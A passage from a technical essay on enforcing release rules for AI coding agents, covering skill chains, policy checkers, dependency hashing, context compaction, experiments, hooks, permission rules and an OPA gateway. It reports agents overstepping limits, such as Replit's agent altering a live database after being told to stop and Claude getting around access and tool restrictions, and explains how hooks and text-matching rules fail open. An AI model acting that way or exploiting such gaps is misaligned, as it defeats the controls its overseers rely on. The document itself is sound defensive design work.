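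Each rule must therefore state whether it applies to its own step or to the whole chain. The chain also needs a limit on how long the system may stay half-changed, which neither skill sets. Engineers can make the gap less dangerous by splitting the migration. On the first Sunday they add the new format alongside the old one, on Monday they deploy version 5.0, and on a later Sunday they remove the old format. Between those Sundays the database works with both versions of the service, so engineers can still roll back, and rollbacks are exempt from the change window.

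The same question of scope applies to roles. The migration requires a database-admin role, and the deployment requires the deployer role. If both requirements cover the whole chain, one person and one agent must each hold both roles. Administrators may grant them, but the company may have separated the roles so that nobody could change both the payment code and the payment records alone. In that case, granting both roles would let the chain pass every role check but defeat the separation of duties. To preserve that separation, a database administrator has to start the migration and a different person with the deployer role has to start the deployment.

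### Permitted steps in a forbidden order

Some rules concern what an agent does across several steps. An agent investigating failed payments may be allowed to read customer records and to email the company's payment processor. If it reads the records and then sends the email, confidential data may leave the company. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) uses a similar example and points out that inspecting either step alone would not reveal the violation. Checks on individual calls also miss a large refund that an agent splits into small credits.

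Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, estimated how often published skills create such combinations. From 1,520 skills in a public registry, they kept the 651 that passed a check for dangerous sets of abilities, such as reading files and sending data out. These form 211,575 pairs, and a pattern-matching scanner flagged 22.25% of them as dangerous in combination. After a person reviewed 200 of the scanner's findings with the help of two models, they estimated that 18.2% of findings were real. Under a further assumption about how the findings overlap, this amounts to roughly 4% of all pairs.

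An agent with two abilities that are dangerous together won't necessarily use them. When Wang and colleagues directly asked models to download and run a program, Claude Haiku 4.5 at least tried to download it in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 downloaded it but didn't run it, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. Compliance was highest with no skills installed, so the request and the model mattered more than the pair of skills.

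A rule in one skill can also be missing from another skill that needs it. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a bundle of skills from Databricks, a data-software company. The core skill tells the agent to stop if the Databricks command-line tool is older than version 0.292.0, but the skills that deploy software don't mention this. In one run, the version check did not return a matching result and the agent went ahead anyway. The commands were harmless stand-ins, but in live use an outdated tool could have left a deployment half-applied. If a chain inherits only the rules of the skills in it, it will lack the version rule whenever it leaves out the core skill.

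### Policies on paths

Kaptein and colleagues treat each policy, numbered j, as a function of what the agent has done so far and what it proposes to do next:

**πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s∗, Σ) → [0, 1]**

- **A** is the agent, including its registered purpose and owner. (In the deployment formula, A stood for approval.)
- **Pᵢ** is the path, a list of the i steps taken so far, each with its type, input and output.
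- **s∗** is the proposed next step. The checker knows its type and input but not yet its output.
- **Σ** is a record shared across all the company's agents, for example of which agents have read which confidential data.

The result is the probability that s∗ would violate the policy. A role rule returns only 0 or 1, but a rule about confidential data can return a value in between. In one example policy, the score for sending data outside is the highest sensitivity rating of anything the agent has read, divided by the maximum possible rating. If the most sensitive records it has read are rated 3 out of 5, an outside email scores 0.6. The same email might score 0 if the agent hadn't read those records.

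The checker combines the scores of n policies into one:

**vᵢ = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)**

Scores of 0.6 and 0.2 combine to 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.68. If any policy returns 1, the combined score, vᵢ, is also 1, so for yes-or-no rules this works like the AND in the deployment formula. A decision function, δ, then lets the step pass, pauses it for a hint or a person's approval, or blocks it. The company sets the thresholds to keep the expected number of violating tasks within a risk budget, B.

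The graduated scores are harder to justify. The multiplication gives a true probability only if each score is accurate and the policies' violations are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, which could block a step that no single policy would stop. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They say their company, Kyvvu, lacks the data to calibrate the scores, so its system treats them as a measure of severity.

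Two of their yes-or-no examples are also too loose for releases. One would check permitted hours only once, before the task starts, so a chain that began at 15:55 could continue into the evening. The other would accept any earlier approval on the path, so approval to release the search service could also permit a release of the payment service.

### What the checker must remember

For the change window, a program needs only the current call, the clock and the calendar. Rules about sequences also require a memory that lasts from one skill to the next. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) separates rules that depend on earlier data from those that depend on elapsed time. A release chain could have both:

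| Rule | What the checker must remember |
|---|---|
| Deploy only on weekdays, 09:00–16:00 UTC | Nothing from earlier steps |
| Send nothing outside after reading customer records | The highest sensitivity of data read so far |
| Deploy version 5.0 only to a database already converted | Which databases the agent has converted, and whether each conversion finished |
| Deploy within 48 hours of the migration | When the migration ended |
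| Keep two departments' data apart | What every agent has read from each department |

Kaptein and colleagues keep a few values for each task and update them after every step, so the checker doesn't have to reread the whole path each time. These values must carry over when one agent delegates to another. Otherwise, a second agent could read the customer records and the first could email the summary. Kaptein and colleagues leave open exactly what should pass back to the first agent, but include at least the highest sensitivity level. *CONTINUITY* (2026) similarly requires that data keep their security markings through ordinary steps.

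A company can list the allowed sequences of tool calls instead of describing the forbidden ones. Under *Sapien* (2026), a tool call goes ahead only if it and the calls before it could be the start of an allowed sequence. This also stops harmful sequences that nobody foresaw, but someone has to describe the allowed ones, and the agent has less freedom to assemble its own.

Li and colleagues tested whether memory helps a checker catch violations. Their checker, VIGIL, examines the whole run so far. On 152 labelled runs, it caught 69 of the 72 that broke a rule and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 80. Two checkers that judge each call on its own caught 34 and 40 of the 72. On a different benchmark, where most violations are visible in a single call, those two caught at least 95%, so VIGIL's advantage is specific to rules about order and earlier data. VIGIL can't check the individual actions inside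 a script. It missed a script that created an archive and deleted the original without the required check in between, because neither action appeared as a separate tool call.

### When the contents change after approval

A company may approve a chain of skills, one of which then changes. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who authorises a skill called invoice-pay to make one payment. The skill relies on a helper, bank-wire 2.1, which then updates to 2.2. The new version contacts an analytics service and changes the recipient. Nothing in invoice-pay's own folder has changed, so its signature is still valid and the old permission carries over to the new behaviour.

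A hash of the approved call might not catch such a change in a release, because the deployment command and its arguments stay the same even if an updated monitoring helper tolerates ten times as many errors during the canary.

Zhu and Wang's system, ClosureBound, ties permission to the exact contents:

1. It lists everything the skill can use for the task, including files, other skills, software packages, tools, models and outside services, and records how they connect.
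2. It calculates a hash, ρ, from the list and the connections.
3. The permission stores ρ along with the task, the effects allowed and an expiry time.
4. Just before the action takes effect, ClosureBound rebuilds the list and calculates the hash again. The action proceeds only if the hashes match and the effect is within the permission.

Any relevant change requires a new permission. ClosureBound also translates actions into a common form, so a payment through a browser is subject to the same limits as one through the bank's API. It blocks any command whose effects it can't determine.

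Zhu and Wang tested it on 32 unsafe cases and 8 harmless ones, alongside versions with some checks removed:

| What the version checks | Unsafe cases allowed, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| The skill's description of itself | 32 |
| The skill's own folder | 26 |
| All dependencies, once, when the skill loads | 20 |
| The effect, just before it happens, but not the dependencies | 16 |
| Dependencies and effect, without a final recheck | 8 |
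| Everything (ClosureBound) | 0 |

The full version also decided all eight harmless cases correctly. A search through 84,608 states of a simplified model found no violation, and all six deliberately weakened versions failed. These results support the design's logic, but Zhu and Wang wrote the cases and the program together, and the weakened versions fail because of the checks they lack. The tests involved no live agents or real payments, and the program isn't public.

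ClosureBound depends on a complete list of dependencies, which is hard to compile for current skills. Zhu and Wang examined 549 skills published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 526 with additional files, only 21 named all of those files in SKILL.md, and 67 linked to files outside their own folder. An outside service may also change in ways that hashing can't detect. Exact matching also means that every update to a helper requires another permission request. Zhu and Wang suggest showing reviewers exactly what changed, or approving a range of versions in advance.

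### Checks before the first step

A program can read the rules of the whole chain, including its failure branches, and find many conflicts before the agent changes anything. If the agent assembles the chain itself, the program has to check the agent's plan and every revision of it. The checks before each call are still necessary because someone may declare a freeze while the chain is running.

If the permitted hours apply to the whole chain, the program finds the times common to all the windows and rejects the chain if there are none or they are too short for the work. If the hours apply to individual steps, it looks for the schedule with the shortest gap between steps. For example, if the company allows a system to stay half-changed for at most 12 hours, the program rejects the Sunday migration and weekday deployment because the gap between them is at least 27 hours.

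Role and approval rules need to be checked together, because each step may have a qualified person even when no assignment of people to steps satisfies every rule. The workflow satisfiability problem is to decide whether a valid assignment exists. *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers* (2021) gives the example of a purchase order, where the same person may not both sign and countersign the record of goods received. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) defines a set of rules as satisfiable if at least one valid assignment exists.

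Suppose three different people must start the migration, start the deployment and approve it. Ben is the only database administrator, Ana is the only deployer and also a release manager, and Chloe is a release manager. Ben can migrate, Ana can deploy and Chloe can approve. If Chloe is on leave, only Ana can deploy or approve, and she can't do both, so the release can't be completed. The program should check for this before Ben starts the migration on Sunday. According to *Constraint Expressions and Workflow Satisfiability* (2013), the general problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case. With three steps and a dozen staff, though, a program can try all 1,728 assignments.

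The last check covers the links between skills. Bakal warns that when different teams write skills, two may lead to each other in a loop, or one may point to a skill that has been renamed or deleted. Some loops, such as retrying after a failure, are useful but need a limit. Li and colleagues found that NVIDIA's skills set no limit in a workflow that kept resubmitting jobs to expensive processors after failed evaluations, and NVIDIA acknowledged the cost problem.

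Bakal wants the loop check to run whenever someone commits a change. The check for missing skills also has to run on deletions and cover every skill that refers to the deleted one. If a team deletes the rollback skill, the deployment skill's file doesn't change, and the company might not notice the broken link until a canary fails.

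## When only the model applies the rules

The easiest way to use a governance section is to write it into SKILL.md and rely on the model to follow it. A forbidden release can then go ahead either because the rules are missing from the prompt when the model requests the deployment, or because they are there and the model breaks them. Clearer wording doesn't help if the rules are missing.

Take only the requests that the rules ought to stop, such as releases on a Saturday. The share that go ahead anyway is:

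**b = p × v + (1 − p) × u**

Here p is the share of these requests for which the rules are in the prompt, v is how often the model breaks the rules when they are there, and u is how often it makes the release when they aren't. u is probably high, since a prompt without the rules gives the model little reason to refuse a release. With invented values of 90% for p, 1% for v and 80% for u, b is 8.9%. Reducing v to zero would only lower b to 8%, while getting the rules into every prompt would lower it to 1%.

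### When the agent never loads the skill

Suppose an engineer types "put payment 4.2.0 live" on a Saturday. According to Anthropic, the prompt contains only the deployment skill's name and description until she or the model invokes the skill. The deployment command also works without the skill. If the model judges the request to be simple and calls the command directly, the permitted hours never enter the prompt.

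The model chooses skills by their descriptions, so when a skill doesn't trigger, the most obvious cause is a poor match between its description and the request. A description about "deploying microservices" may not trigger the skill when someone asks to put a version live. Anthropic advises adding words to the description that users would naturally say.

Skill descriptions also have to share limited space. In May 2026, Claude Code limited all skill descriptions together to 1% of the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Above that limit, it kept every skill's name but dropped the descriptions of the skills the user invoked least. Yahoo put 87 skills into use. At about 100 tokens each, the names and descriptions of that many skills would fit into 1% of a million-token window (10,000 tokens) but not 1% of a 200,000-token window (2,000 tokens). A skill for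 a risky operation that someone performs twice a year would lose its description before a skill for formatting code.

A setting meant to make a skill safer can have the same effect. The disable-model-invocation field lets only the user start a skill, and it also hides the skill from the model. An engineer who types "/deploy payment" gets the rules along with the procedure. If she asks for the same release in her own words, Claude can't load the skill, but it can still request the deployment command without the skill's rules.

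Rules may also fail to reach the model when the main agent delegates a task. A subagent has its own context window, so it does not automatically receive the rules that the main agent has loaded. If the main agent delegates "deploy payment 4.2.0", the subagent has the approval rule only if someone preloaded the skill, the subagent loads it itself, or the main agent repeats the rule in its message.

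Bakal reports several problems with loading skills at Yahoo. Some engineers noticed that their AI assistant used the company's search engine first, even when a skill covered the question. Business units had begun to publish their own collections of skills, and the assistant sometimes picked one from the wrong team. In one case, it loaded a generic skill for a question about a build system, although the engineer's team had a specific one. With deployment skills, the same mistake could lead a model to correctly follow another team's hours and approval rules. Bakal considers this a gap in the framework, which assumes a single collection and doesn't specify which of several takes precedence.

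The right skill can also be out of date. Yahoo's engineers installed the skills once and updated them by hand, and nothing compared their copy with the current one at the start of a session. Some were using month-old versions, so a recent change to the permitted hours would not have reached their agents. Only about 12% of Yahoo's roughly 2,000 engineers had installed the collection, so a rule that existed only in a skill would have no effect on the other engineers' agents.

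### What a long session loses

An agent can lose rules that it loaded earlier in a session. As the session approaches the limit of the context window, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, a step that Anthropic calls compaction. It then puts the text of the skills used so far back into the prompt, within limits. In May 2026, according to Anthropic, it kept the first 5,000 tokens of each skill, up to 25,000 tokens in total. It started with the most recently invoked skill, so older skills could drop out completely.

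Suppose an engineer has used six skills in one session, beginning with the deployment skill. After compaction, Claude Code works backwards from the latest:

| Skill | Length in tokens | What Claude Code keeps | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (used sixth) | 7,000 | First 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Security scan (fifth) | 9,000 | First 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Test repair (fourth) | 5,500 | First 5,000 | 10,000 |
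| Documentation (third) | 6,000 | First 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Database migration (second) | 8,000 | First 5,000 | 0 |
| Deployment (first) | 3,000 | Nothing | 0 |

The deployment skill is the shortest of the six, and the agent loses all of it because it used that skill first. Suppose the agent had released the search service that morning. At 14:00 the engineer writes, "Now do the same for payment." The summary probably mentions the canary and the successful release, so the agent has a pattern to copy, and it still has the deployment command. But the search service is not in Tier 1, so its release needed no approval, and the summary is unlikely to mention a rule that never came up.

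Claude Code keeps the database migration skill but cuts its last 3,000 tokens. Since Claude Code keeps the start of the file, Anthropic advises authors to put the most important instructions near the top. Bakal and Liu both list a skill's procedure before its governance rules. In a long skill, that order puts the rules closer to the part that Claude Code cuts. Shorter skills also help. Six skills of 4,000 tokens each would take 24,000 tokens, and all of them would fit.

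Instructions the user typed into the conversation have less protection than skills. An instruction such as "No releases until I say so" survives compaction only if the summary includes it. After compaction, Claude Code reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions for the agent. A company could put one line there telling the agent to load the deployment skill before any release, and keep the rules in the skill. Invoking the skill again after compaction also restores its full text.

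Some current models have a million-token context window, so compaction happens less often than it used to, but it works the same way. Even without compaction, an agent in a long session can follow outdated rules, because Claude Code does not re-read a skill's file on later turns. If someone adds a freeze to the file at noon, an agent that loaded the skill at 11:00 continues with the old text until somebody invokes the skill again.

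### Liu's experiments with skill text

Anthropic says that when a skill seems to lose its influence after the first reply, its text is usually still in the prompt and the model is choosing other tools or approaches. It suggests stronger wording, or a hook where the behaviour has to be certain.

Liu tested how much the wording matters in three experiments in May 2026. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. The experiment closest to a deployment rule gave eight models simulated tools for systems such as customer records, email and contracts. Some tools only read data. Others made high-risk changes, and the simulation blocked every call to them. The general tool instructions did not reveal which calls were risky, and the simulated users pressed directly for the forbidden action. Liu recorded 192 runs under four conditions:

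- no skill at all
- a minimal skill with a basic workflow and the required behaviour
- a plain expanded skill, with about as much information as the contractual one but without its fields
- a contractual skill, organised under Liu's headings such as Permissions and Human Gates

Liu gives the number of high-risk attempts for each model. Added up, they come to:

| Condition | High-risk attempts | Models with at least one attempt |
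|---|---|---|
| No skill | 42 | 7 of 8 |
| Minimal skill | 4 | 2 of 8 |
| Plain expanded skill | 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Contractual skill | 6 | 2 of 8 |

Having any skill made a large difference. The no-skill condition resembles an agent that has the tools but never loaded the skill, so these figures are also a reason to take loading failures seriously. The contract format brought no measurable benefit here. The shortest skill had the fewest attempts, but the differences between 4, 6 and 8 attempts are too small to rank the three versions.

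The totals also don't show the large differences between models. Three models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi-K2.6, made 33 of the 42 attempts without a skill, but only two between them with each version of the skill. Claude Opus 4.7 made two attempts without a skill and two with the minimal one, but six with the plain expanded one and four with the contractual one.

The sample is small. If Liu split the runs evenly, each model had only six per condition, and a model that tried a forbidden action in 20% of runs would still have about a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of trying none in all six. Two models made 12 attempts each without a skill, so with an even split they must have tried more than once in some runs, and the counts don't show what share of runs included an attempt. Liu also notes that some models avoided the risky tools partly by being cautious with the read-only ones, so their low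 counts may partly reflect how little they did overall.

The simulated tools blocked every attempt, and no model claimed afterwards that a blocked action had gone through. With real tools and no such block, the six attempts under the contractual skill could have become unauthorised changes.

Another of Liu's experiments compared the same four conditions on written work. Eight models each completed 15 invented tasks in sales, contract finance and code review, twice per condition, for 960 outputs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the outputs, but neither scored its own. The average scores across the eight models were 4.65 without a skill, 4.80 with the minimal skill, 4.90 with the plain expanded one and 4.94 with the contractual one. Most of the improvement came from the added information. The contractual version beat the plain expanded one on six models and scored slightly lower on two.

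Liu rewrote eight public skills in the contract format and had six models carry out 48 invented tasks twice with each version. The tasks included missing information, failed tools and requests to overstep the skill's limits. Critical errors fell from 8.3% with the original skills to 1.3% with the rewritten ones, and cases where the model did more than the task allowed fell from 2.2% to 0.3%. In direct comparisons, the rewritten skill won 496 times, the original won 71 times and 585 were ties.

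The experiment did not compare the contract format with a plain expanded version, so this result supports the format less strongly than it appears to. A rewrite that adds an approval rule the original lacked could reduce errors whatever heading the rule appears under. The only judges were two models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored every output, including their own, and may have given higher scores to the tidier structure that the rewritten skills encourage. Liu acknowledges that model judges do not replace expert human review.

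Taken together, the experiments support writing the approval rule down and including it in the model's context. They give little reason to expect that a model will follow the rule more often under a "Human Gates" heading than in a clear sentence.

### What Yahoo measured

Engineers used Yahoo's 87 skills for real work, but Bakal measured the engineers' experience and not whether agents kept to the rules. Of the 67 engineers who responded to an anonymous survey in May 2026, 40 were active users. The active users reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week, and 75% agreed that the skills reduced the mental effort of remembering Yahoo's conventions.

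On the question closest to this subject, about two-thirds of the active users who answered agreed that the skills helped them follow the company's security, compliance and cost policies on the first try. That is encouraging, but engineers can only report the breaches they know about. An engineer might well agree even if her agent had skipped an approval that she didn't know the company required.

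Bakal reports other weaknesses. The team that built the skills also designed the survey, and 21 of the 40 active users came from the business unit that maintained them. Half of the active users received a more capable model during the same period. The study had no comparison group without the skills.

Yahoo logs which skills load in each session for users who opt in, but Bakal did not analyse those logs. A company could match such logs with its deployment records and count the releases that an agent made without the deployment skill in its prompt. That would give an estimate of p, the share of requests for which the model has the rules, which can't be estimated from the survey.

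### Tests of agents against written policies

Benchmarks come closer to measuring v, how often a model breaks rules it has. One of the most widely used is τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with a written company policy. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes its airline, retail and telecom versions. In some tasks, the user asks for something the policy forbids, and the agent must refuse. In others, the agent must make a permitted change correctly. Without the second kind, an agent that refused everything would get full marks. In the telecom tasks, only the user can take some of the required steps, so the agent has to wait for the user at the right moment, much as a release agent has to wait for an approver.

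*PolicyGuard* (2026) tested agents on the airline tasks with the policy only in the prompt, which is also how a skill's rules reach a model. Its measure, pass^4, counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all four attempts. Even frontier models, including GPT 5.4, fell substantially short on this measure, and the paper concludes that agents need an enforcement layer outside the prompt. The paper proposes such a layer itself, which is a reason for caution about that conclusion, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

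A measure that requires four successes is strict. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, with independent attempts, passes all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The strictness is justified because companies make far more than four releases. In the hypothetical company with 60 Tier-1 releases a week, an agent that skipped the approval rule in 0.5% of them would make about 16 unapproved releases a year.

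A τ²-bench score still can't serve as an estimate of v for the deployment skill. An agent can fail a task by making a permitted change incorrectly, without breaking any rule. The airline policy also runs to several pages, including conditions on what the agent must offer customers and what it must ask them to confirm. The deployment skill has four short rules, which should be easier to follow.

*MANTRA* (2026) is closer to the deployment case because it tests whether agents' tool calls comply with written procedures. In one example, employees buying hardware must follow rules on when to use internal stock and which approvals must come before a purchase. The Tier-1 rule is the same, with a release in place of the purchase. MANTRA has automatically generated 285 tests across six domains. It validates them with an SMT solver, which checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together,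 so that it can repair contradictions before accepting a test.

Contradictions in the policy can make an agent look worse than it is. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that an ambiguous policy can be mistaken for an agent's error. Bakal's deployment skill is ambiguous in this way because it has both fixed hours and a separate calendar. Two testers could score the same release differently, and a model has no better way to decide than they do.

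Scores don't transfer easily between agents either. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that changing the harness, the software around a fixed model, alters how well the model complies with banking conduct rules, and that the effect differs from model to model. A company that sees a good score should therefore check whether the test used a harness similar to its own.

The most useful test is the one the company runs on its own skill. It can replace the deployment command with a harmless stand-in that records each call, then ask the agent for releases that the rules forbid, such as one on a Saturday, one of the payment service without approval, and one requested by an analyst without the deployer role. It should also request permitted releases, to catch an agent that refuses too much. Some runs should start from a fresh prompt and others after compaction, to distinguish rules the agent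 lost from rules it still had but broke.

Such a test needs many runs. If n independent runs produce no breach, the company can only be 95% confident that the true breach rate is below about 3/n. To claim that the agent breaks the rule less than 1% of the time, the company would need around 300 clean runs, and it would have to repeat them after changing the model or harness.

### When a restriction stands in the way

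A benchmark also may not show what an agent does when a restriction prevents it from finishing its task. Replit's agent changed a live database despite repeated written instructions to stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes more recent cases, some on the websites of US government agencies. Anthropic sorts them into four categories. In two, Claude got around a restriction, either on access to data or in one of its own tools. In the other two, it exploited a software flaw or submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and it considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September.

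The report describes examples without giving a rate, so a company can't use it to estimate how often its release agent would ignore an approval rule. The examples do make it harder to assume that an agent will stop when it meets a restriction. Where the approval rule exists only in the skill's text, the agent doesn't have to look for a way around it, because the deployment command is already available. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), so its response did not rely on Claude's restraint.

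## Enforcing the rules outside the model

At 14:00 UTC on a Tuesday, the release agent requests a deployment of the payment service. Up to four programs could check the request before the deployment changes production. The skill may instruct the agent to run a validator script, the harness may run a hook, a gateway may hold the production credentials, and the production system may run an admission check on each change before accepting it.

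| Check | What it receives | Who can skip or alter it | If it crashes or times out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator script in the skill | Whatever arguments the model passes | The model can skip it; anyone who edits the skill can alter it | The model reads the error and decides what to do |
| Hook in the harness | The tool call itself | Whoever controls the harness's settings | In Claude Code, the call usually goes ahead unless the hook's author chose otherwise |
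| Gateway | The call and the identities attached to it; it looks up the rest | The gateway's administrators | No release, provided the gateway alone holds the credentials |
| Admission check | The finished change and the account making it | The production system's administrators | The system rejects the change, if the administrators chose that setting |

The gateway is the best place for the deployment formula because it can look up roles, tiers and approvals, and the agent can't reach production except through it. The validator and the hook are still useful because they catch bad requests earlier.

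### Validators before, during and after a release

A validator in a skill's folder is an ordinary file. Anthropic's example folder includes one called validate.sh, labeled "Script Claude can execute". The model decides whether to run it, which arguments to pass and how to act on the result. The model might check the search service and then deploy the payment service, or check the window at 15:50 and deploy at 16:10. If the script hangs, the model may retry, stop or continue without a result.

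When the harness runs the same script before every deployment call, the model makes none of these choices. The harness passes the actual call to the script and blocks the call if the script rejects it.

What a validator can prevent depends on when it runs:

| When | Example | What it can still prevent | Matching event in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Is the change window open? | The whole release | Before a tool call |
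| During | Are error rates normal with 5% of traffic on the new version? | Moving the other 95% | Before the second deployment call |
| After | Is the new version healthy? | Only further damage, by prompting a rollback | After a tool call, or when the agent is about to finish |

Hooks run only at fixed events, and there may be no such event during the ten-minute watch between the two deployment calls. If the agent's session crashes in those ten minutes, no hook runs and 5% of customers stay on the new version. The deployment system therefore needs its own monitor that can withdraw the canary.

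Yahoo's agents ran their validators before declaring a task complete. Claude Code can enforce that step with a hook that runs when Claude is about to finish and sends it back to work if the check fails. However, Anthropic explains that Claude can still finish if the hook's script is missing, because Claude can't repair a hook that won't run.

### A check that runs when the skill loads

A skill's instructions can also include a command that Claude Code runs before the model receives them. If the deployment skill contains the line below and the script exits with an error, Claude Code aborts the invocation, and Claude never receives the instructions.

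```text
!`check-window`
```

This works well for a request on a Saturday, because the agent learns at once that it can't start. It is weaker as a guarantee. Anthropic documents several cases in which the skill loads without a completed check:

- **Timeout.** After two minutes by default, Claude Code may move the command to the background and load the skill anyway. The author can avoid this by giving the script a shorter time limit of its own, after which it exits with an error.
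- **Auto mode.** In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of most permission prompts. If the command would normally need the user's approval, Claude Code can load the skill with an instruction telling Claude to run the command first. Whether the check runs then depends on the model.
- **Synced skills.** When a skill comes from the user's claude.ai account, Claude Code doesn't run its load-time commands on her machine. The model may receive the command as text instead.

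The check also runs only once per invocation, so a skill that loads at 15:50 stays in the conversation after the window closes at 16:00. The deployment command remains available even if the skill aborts, so it needs its own rule.

### Permission rules in Claude Code

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. A deny rule blocks a tool call, an ask rule makes Claude Code ask the user for approval, and an allow rule lets the call run without asking. Anthropic states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules, and that instructions in a prompt can't change what they permit.

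Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. A more specific rule gets no priority. A company could use this order for a simple version of the Tier-1 rule:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "ask": ["Bash(deploy payment *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(deploy *)"]
  }
}
```

The command "deploy search 7.1" matches only the allow rule, so it runs. The command "deploy payment 4.2.0" matches both the allow rule and the ask rule, and Claude Code prompts the user because it checks ask rules first. To declare a freeze, the company could add a deny rule for "deploy *", which would block both commands. The company couldn't then exempt the search service with an allow rule, because an allow rule never overrides a deny rule.

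These settings are cruder than the deployment formula. Someone has to list the Tier-1 services by hand, so the settings don't update when the service catalogue changes. The user who asked for the release also answers the prompt, so there is no separation of duties.

The rules also work by matching the text of a command. Anthropic cautions that a deny or ask rule covers the way Claude usually writes a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It recommends a sandbox for limits on files and network access that don't depend on that text. A text rule is good at stopping ordinary mistakes, but a company shouldn't rely on it against an agent that tries another way after a refusal.

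A deny rule for a whole tool is stricter because it removes the tool from the model's context. A company could deny the release agent a command line and give it a single deployment tool that accepts only a service and a build.

### Hooks and what happens when they fail

A hook can check conditions that a text rule can't express, such as the state of the change calendar. Before a tool call, Claude Code sends the hook the tool's name and arguments as structured data. The hook can block the call, make Claude Code prompt the user, or skip the prompt. It can't override a deny or ask rule.

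The defaults are risky for a governance rule. When a hook fails, Claude Code usually lets the call continue to the ordinary permission rules, as Anthropic explains. Since version 2.1.295, an author can set the hook's onFailure field to "block":

| Result of a hook that prints nothing | Default | With onFailure set to "block" |
|---|---|---|
| Exit code 0 | Call continues | Call continues |
| Exit code 2 | Claude Code blocks the call | Claude Code blocks the call |
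| Exit code 1, which programs usually return on an error | Call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |
| Timeout | Call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |
| Script missing | Call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |

Suppose the calendar service goes down during a Christmas freeze, and the hook's script exits with code 1 because it can't reach the service. By default, the release still goes ahead if the permission rules allow it. The company can test for this by temporarily removing the script and requesting a harmless command that the hook covers. If the command runs, the hook does not block on failure.

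Claude Code registers a hook defined in a skill's frontmatter when the user or Claude invokes the skill, and keeps it active until the session ends, even if compaction drops the skill's instructions. But if the agent calls the deployment command without loading the skill, this hook isn't registered and can't check the call. If the skill's author sets "once" on the hook, Claude Code removes it after its first successful run, which would leave the second deployment call unchecked.

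A hook in the company's settings doesn't depend on the skill. Users can turn off ordinary hooks with one setting, but only an administrator can turn off those in managed settings, which the organisation controls. Mods are plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code. Anthropic says a mod can approve a call that a deny rule or hook has blocked, unless the machine has managed settings or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login.

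Even a managed hook can enforce a deployment rule only if it can identify the deployment from the call it receives. If the agent's machine holds a key that production accepts, every program on that machine is a possible route to production.

### A gateway and a worked rule

A gateway solves this by keeping the key off the agent's machine. In Podala Narasimha's design for Kubernetes, tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials and carry out the agent's calls. The gateway can exchange the user's login token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, so a tool server can check the permissions of both.

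The gateway can leave the decision to a policy engine, a program that applies written rules to structured data. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used open-source engine with its own language, Rego. The deployment rule could look like this:

```rego
package release

default decision := "refuse"

decision := "permit" if {
    role_ok
    window_open
    approval_ok
}

decision := "wait" if {
    role_ok
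    window_open
    not approval_ok
    input.approval == "none"
}

role_ok if {
    "deployer" in input.person_roles
    "deployer" in input.agent_roles
}

window_open if {
    now := time.now_ns()
    time.weekday(now) in {"Monday", "Tuesday", "Wednesday", "Thursday", "Friday"}
    [hour, _, _] := time.clock(now)
    hour >= 9
    hour < 16
    input.freeze == false
}

approval_ok if input.tier in {2, 3}
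approval_ok if input.approval == "approved"
```

The lines inside a pair of braces must all be true. Either of the two approval_ok lines is enough. OPA reads the time from its own clock, in UTC. This short version leaves out emergency exceptions and rollbacks.

For the payment release at 14:00 on Tuesday, the gateway looks up the facts and sends OPA this request:

```json
{
  "person_roles": ["deployer"],
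  "agent_roles": ["deployer"],
  "service": "payment",
  "tier": 1,
  "freeze": false,
  "approval": "none"
}
```

OPA evaluates it as follows:

1. Both accounts hold the deployer role, so role_ok is true.
2. It is a weekday, the hour is 14 and there is no freeze, so window_open is true.
3. The tier is not 2 or 3 and nobody has approved the call, so approval_ok is not true.
4. The conditions for "permit" fail and those for "wait" hold, so the decision is "wait".

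The gateway stores the call and requests approval from the release managers. If one approves at 14:20, the gateway confirms that her approval is for this exact call and sends the request to OPA again with "approved". OPA then returns "permit". At 16:10 it would return "refuse", because window_open would no longer be true.

The rule handles missing data safely. In Rego, a condition that refers to a missing value doesn't hold. If the calendar lookup fails and the gateway leaves out the freeze field, OPA refuses the release. If the tier is missing, the release waits for approval.

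Writing the first approval line as "input.tier != 1" would remove that protection, although it looks equivalent for a company with three tiers. If the catalogue sent the tier as the text "1" instead of the number, or sent an empty value (null), the value would not equal 1 and the payment service would no longer need approval. Listing the tiers that don't need approval avoids both errors.

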